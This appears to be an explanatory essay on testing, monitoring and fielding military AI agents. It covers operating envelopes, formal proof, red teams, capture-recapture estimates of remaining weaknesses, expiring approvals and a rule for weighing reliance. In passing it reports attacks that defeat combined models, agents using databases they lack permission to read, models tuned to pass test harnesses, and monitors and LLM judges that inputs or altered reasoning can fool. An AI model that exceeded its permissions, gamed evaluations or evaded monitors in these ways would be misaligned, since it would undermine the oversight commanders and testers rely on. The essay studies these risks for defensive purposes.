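Suppose an agent proposes two changes to where units should go. One moves a maintenance unit. The other, an hour before the main attack, removes the unit screening it. A tester who treats both as ordinary reassignments might test only the harmless one.

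Another agent keeps a shared picture of ships at sea and passes it from one watch to the next. It also passes on its own guesses without marking them as guesses. These guesses affect its later behaviour, but nobody has changed the software, so no rule requires a new test.

Agents can also fail as a group even when each does its own job well. Three agents might produce sound plans for supplies, strikes and reconnaissance, but each plan might assume a different location for the troops. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs from a combination of two models 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

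The military scenarios are invented, and the researchers did not test any agents. They relied on public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Their review is therefore good evidence that the published methods leave gaps, but it does not show how often those gaps will cause agents to fail.

### Why narrow claims are easier to support

The claim that Agent Network gives commanders sound advice covers more situations than any practical set of tests could represent. Much less argument is needed to support the claim that one agent summarises ship reports from four named databases and cannot change those databases. Testers can sample the reports and check that the agent has no write permission.

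Richard and colleagues think testers could support claims of this kind about an agent's role, the steps it takes, the rules that constrain it and how much its behaviour varies between runs. The steps matter because an agent can reach the right answer after reading a database it had no permission to use, and a test that grades only the answer would pass it. To measure variation, testers can repeat the same task many times with the same starting memory. Otherwise they may mistake chance for improvement. In a study that Richard and colleagues cite, the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

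Many of the methods for supporting these claims exist only in early research papers, and nobody has validated them for military command. Narrow claims help only if people keep to them, and an officer in a hurry may ask the ship-report agent to recommend a target. A headquarters that uses agents for 20 jobs also needs evidence for each job and for how the agents interact.

### Operating envelopes and mathematical proof

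When developers can claim only that a system works under certain conditions, an operating envelope limits its use to those conditions. Developers of driverless cars state the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed a car, then choose test scenarios from that range. Richard and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI agents, so that testers can say how much of the stated range they have covered.

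Software can enforce part of the operating envelope. A separate program can check each of an agent's tool requests against written rules and block those that break them. One rule might prevent any agent from adding a site to a strike list until a named officer has confirmed the site's current use. The check does not depend on why an agent made a bad request, so it can stop unforeseen failures that lead to a forbidden action. It cannot stop an agent from giving an officer a wrong answer that breaks no rule.

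Wartime conditions are also harder to describe in advance than driving conditions. An enemy who learns the limits of the envelope may attack outside them, for instance in weather the defender has not approved its drones for. The defender then has to use the drones without that approval or fight without them.

Anjana Rajan and Jonathan Ring, who worked on technology security at the White House until 2025, want the Pentagon to rely on mathematical proof. They argue in Defense One's *The AI arms race will be won on mathematical proof* (2025) that no amount of simulation or red-teaming can secure an AI system that keeps learning. They compare testing to checking a chain one link at a time, and proof to showing that every link must hold, however long the chain. In their main example, a DARPA programme used proof to protect a quadcopter's flight software, and expert teams then failed to hack the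 quadcopter.

A proof shows that if certain assumptions are true, the program has a certain property. Suppose engineers prove that a drone's software will never steer it out of a marked zone. The proof assumes that the drone's position readings are correct. If an enemy sends it false GPS signals, the drone can fly out of the zone even though its software works exactly as the engineers proved.

A proof guarantees the intended behaviour in unforeseen conditions only if its assumptions still hold there, so Rajan and Ring go too far when they write that the guarantee extends even to conditions "not yet imagined". In another of their examples, China secretly corrupts the sensor data of an air defence system in the Taiwan Strait. A proof about the system's software would not show that the data were true. Engineers also have no exact mathematical definition of what a missile looks like to a sensor,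 so they cannot state everything the system should recognise or prove that it will recognise it.

Proof is still better than testing for properties that engineers can state exactly, because it covers every input within the assumptions. Richard and colleagues recommend proof for limits on what an agent may do, since a commander's goal in ordinary language is usually too vague to prove that a system meets it. Testers would have to check the assumptions and everything the proof leaves out.

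### Red teams and the weaknesses they miss

A red team can look for failures that no written limit covers. To imitate an adaptive attacker, it has to change its methods after each repair, as attackers did against KataGo and defences for language models. It should also attack the agents together, since models that seem safe alone may be unsafe in combination.

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, asked companies for an "evaluation harness" to automate some of this work. The programme, MYSTIC DEPOT, is a joint effort with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (DefenseScoop, 2026). The harness would let testers run the same tests on any company's model. According to Michael Peck in Military Times, it should automatically send the model hostile prompts, simulate failing networks, and compare people working alone, AI alone, and the two together.

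A harness like this would help a department that wants to deploy new models within a month. But automated attacks can miss weaknesses that people find, as the contest run by Nasr and colleagues showed. Companies could also tune their models to pass if they learn what the harness tests.

Once a red team has finished, the system's owners will want to know how many weaknesses remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some of them, then checking what share of a later catch has marks. This method is called capture-recapture, and it also works with two red teams that search separately. Suppose team A finds 20 weaknesses, team B finds 15, and 5 are on both lists:

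estimated total = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Team A found 5 of the 15 weaknesses on team B's list, or a third. If it also found a third of all the weaknesses, its 20 weaknesses are a third of an estimated 60. Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different weaknesses, so an estimated 30 remain undiscovered.

That number is rough. Even if there are 60 weaknesses, the overlap could easily have been three or seven by chance instead of five, which would change the estimate to 100 or 43.

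A more serious problem is that some weaknesses are easier to find than others. Both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose a system really has 10 easy weaknesses and 300 hard ones:

| | Easy weaknesses (10) | Hard weaknesses (300) | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 8 (80%) | 12 (4%) | 20 |
| Team B | 6 (60%) | 9 (3%) | 15 |
| Expected on both lists | 4.8 | 0.36 | about 5 |

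The teams would again estimate 60 weaknesses, but the true total is 310. The estimate can also be too high. If one team studies only the radio links and the other only the cameras, their lists will hardly overlap, and they will overestimate the total.

Capture-recapture cannot count failures that an opponent has yet to create. If an enemy designs a new decoy next spring, neither team could have included it this year, so the estimate leaves it out. An estimate of zero would therefore be a poor reason to stop looking for weaknesses, although an estimate that 30 remain is still a good reason to continue.

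### Staged fielding, monitoring and approvals that expire

Some failures appear only in service, so an armed force can introduce a system in stages. An agent might first work alongside staff who do not act on its advice, then advise one headquarters on minor matters, and later advise several. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* describes what DARPA learned when it moved its dogfighting program from simulation to a real aircraft. The program had easily beaten a human pilot in simulation, but test pilots in the aircraft kept switching it off because of the same unusual behaviour that had excited people earlier.

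The rule of three can help set the pace of expansion. After a stage with no failures, the upper bound on expected failures in the next stage is about 30 if it has 10 times as many uses, and about six if it has twice as many. These bounds can be too low, though, because an enemy may save a trick until the system is in wide use, and some failures, such as the overload of Waymo's remote workers, appear only when many units need help at once.

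Monitoring can catch some failures after fielding. A monitor might compare each new input with the training and test data and raise an alarm if the input looks unfamiliar. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 99% of those and 1% of ordinary inputs. In 100,000 inputs, it will raise 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. If about 10 out of 11 alarms are false, staff may begin to ignore all of them. An attacker can also design an input that resembles ordinary data closely enough to avoid being flagged.

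A monitor can also track an agent's behaviour, such as which tools the agent uses and how many steps it takes. Richard and colleagues warn that if the monitor keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour, it may fail to flag a slow decline. One solution is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system and occasionally give the copy and the working agent the same inputs. If their answers diverge, the cause may be something the working agent has learned or stored.

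Developers can use another language model to judge an agent's behaviour, but an attacker may be able to fool the judge. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%.

Someone also has to know which agents exist. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an intelligence security official said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. Many Pentagon offices are starting to deploy agents, and the official was enthusiastic about letting people build their own.

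Approvals that expire would help with this, because an agent would lose its permission unless someone renewed it. An approval could end on a set date, or earlier if someone connects a new tool, replaces the model or sees a large change in behaviour. Richard and colleagues borrow parts of this idea from aviation, nuclear power and medical devices. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* similarly proposes that the Pentagon keep benchmarking models after buying them. Data could also expire. If the database entry for the school at Minab had expired, someone might have had to look at the site again.

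Nobody yet knows how large a change in behaviour should end an approval. Renewal could also become a formality, especially after the cuts to the Pentagon's test office. An approval might expire during a battle, so a named commander would need the power to extend it briefly and accept responsibility for the risk.

### Backups and practice without AI

Users need an alternative when a system fails or its approval ends. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) includes a fallback or "kill switch" in its readiness checks for military AI, along with a way for operators to report problems. Browne, of the US Air Force, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, accept that "there will always be unknown unknowns", so they ask for well-documented evidence instead of complete confidence.

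A backup is most useful if it fails for different reasons from the main system. Suppose each fails once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, the two systems will fail together about once in 10,000 uses. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared cause, that rises to about once in 900. Two agents built on the same model may share many such causes, and so may two different models that read the same outdated database. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend buying from several suppliers, though the benefit, as with combining sensors, depends on how different the systems are.

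Staff who can do the job by hand are a more independent backup, but only if they stay in practice. Richard and colleagues cite research showing that more automation usually improves routine work but makes people slower to recover when the automation fails.

A headquarters could switch off its AI agents on randomly chosen days and record how much work staff complete and how many mistakes they make. If staff can plan 100 strikes a day but the war plan calls for 1,000, the commander knows that manual work can replace only part of the system. These drills take time from other training, and a quiet day will not reproduce the pressure of an attack, but without them the commander could only assume that the manual backup works.

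### Fast reports from users to developers

Users often see failures that testers missed. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) found that people learn a great deal about a system's performance after formal testing ends, and recommended extending test and evaluation into training and operations. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told an audience at the Center for a New American Security that AI may need updates within hours or days during a war. He suggested that some soldiers could qualify to test AI in their own units, so that some updates would not have to go back to a central test site.

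In *Safe and Effective* (2025), Josh Wallin of CNAS says operators should work with developers from early in a programme, when changes are cheaper. He also recommends that contracts require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI, because users and testers may not otherwise know. He argues that the Pentagon should identify AI systems by the features that make them hard to test, instead of waiting for programmes to report themselves.

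Fast reporting shortens the time an enemy can exploit a weakness, but users can report only the failures they notice. Fast reporting can also push developers to issue a fix before anyone has tested it properly, so a unit that receives an update should be able to return quickly to the previous version.

### How much to rely on a system

A commander can use a rough rule to compare what a system adds with the harm its failures could do. Relying on it is worthwhile if

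B > p × C × (1 − d × s).

*B* is the benefit of each use over the best alternative, *p* is the chance of failure, and *C* is the harm from a failure that nobody corrects. *d* is the chance that somebody notices the failure in time, and *s* is the chance that a substitute then works. Rearranging the rule gives the highest failure rate that the commander can accept:

p = B / (C × (1 − d × s)).

Suppose each use brings a benefit of 1 unit and each uncorrected failure does 1,000 units of harm. The last column uses the rule of three to show how many independent trials without a failure testers would need:

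| Chance of noticing in time | Chance that a substitute works | Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 5% | 60 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.53% | 570 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.11% | 2,730 |
| 90% | 0% | 0.10% | 3,000 |

A good monitor and a good substitute can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed, but neither helps much without the other.

The table does not cover attacks. If an opponent keeps repeating an attack that works, *p* may be close to 1 until somebody notices. An armed force should therefore keep its older method until the force could survive a complete failure of the new system for as long as a repair would take.

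Under this rule, Agent Network could start summarising ship reports fairly early if officers can compare its summaries with radar. It should not add fixed sites to a strike list without an independent check, because a mistake could kill many people and might not be noticed until the missile had landed.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. According to Air University, he has also said that the Pentagon now treats barriers such as test and evaluation as "operational risks". Critics writing for Inkstick object that this approach measures success by how fast the Pentagon adopts technology, without regard to reliability. The pressure to move quickly is likely to continue, since *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous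 Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the new command to begin operating by October 2027.

Hegseth is right that waiting can lead to deaths. In the rule, this harm is part of *B*, which is large when the alternative is poor. Crews cannot stop a ballistic missile by hand, so even an unreliable air defence system may be much better than none. But *B* and *C* differ from one job to another, so no general statement about speed can show whether a particular system is ready. Shanahan warned that AI left without updates during a war could become worse than having none, but also that rushing systems into service to compete with China would expose failures on the battlefield.

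The benefit of more testing can be weighed against the delay in the same units. If staff would use a system 1,000 times a month, another month of testing loses 1,000 units of benefit, which equals the harm from one uncorrected failure. The delay is worthwhile if testers expect it to prevent more than one such failure over the system's life. If staff would use the system only 10 times a month, the delay loses 10 units and is worthwhile if it has more than a 1-in-100 chance of preventing such a failure.
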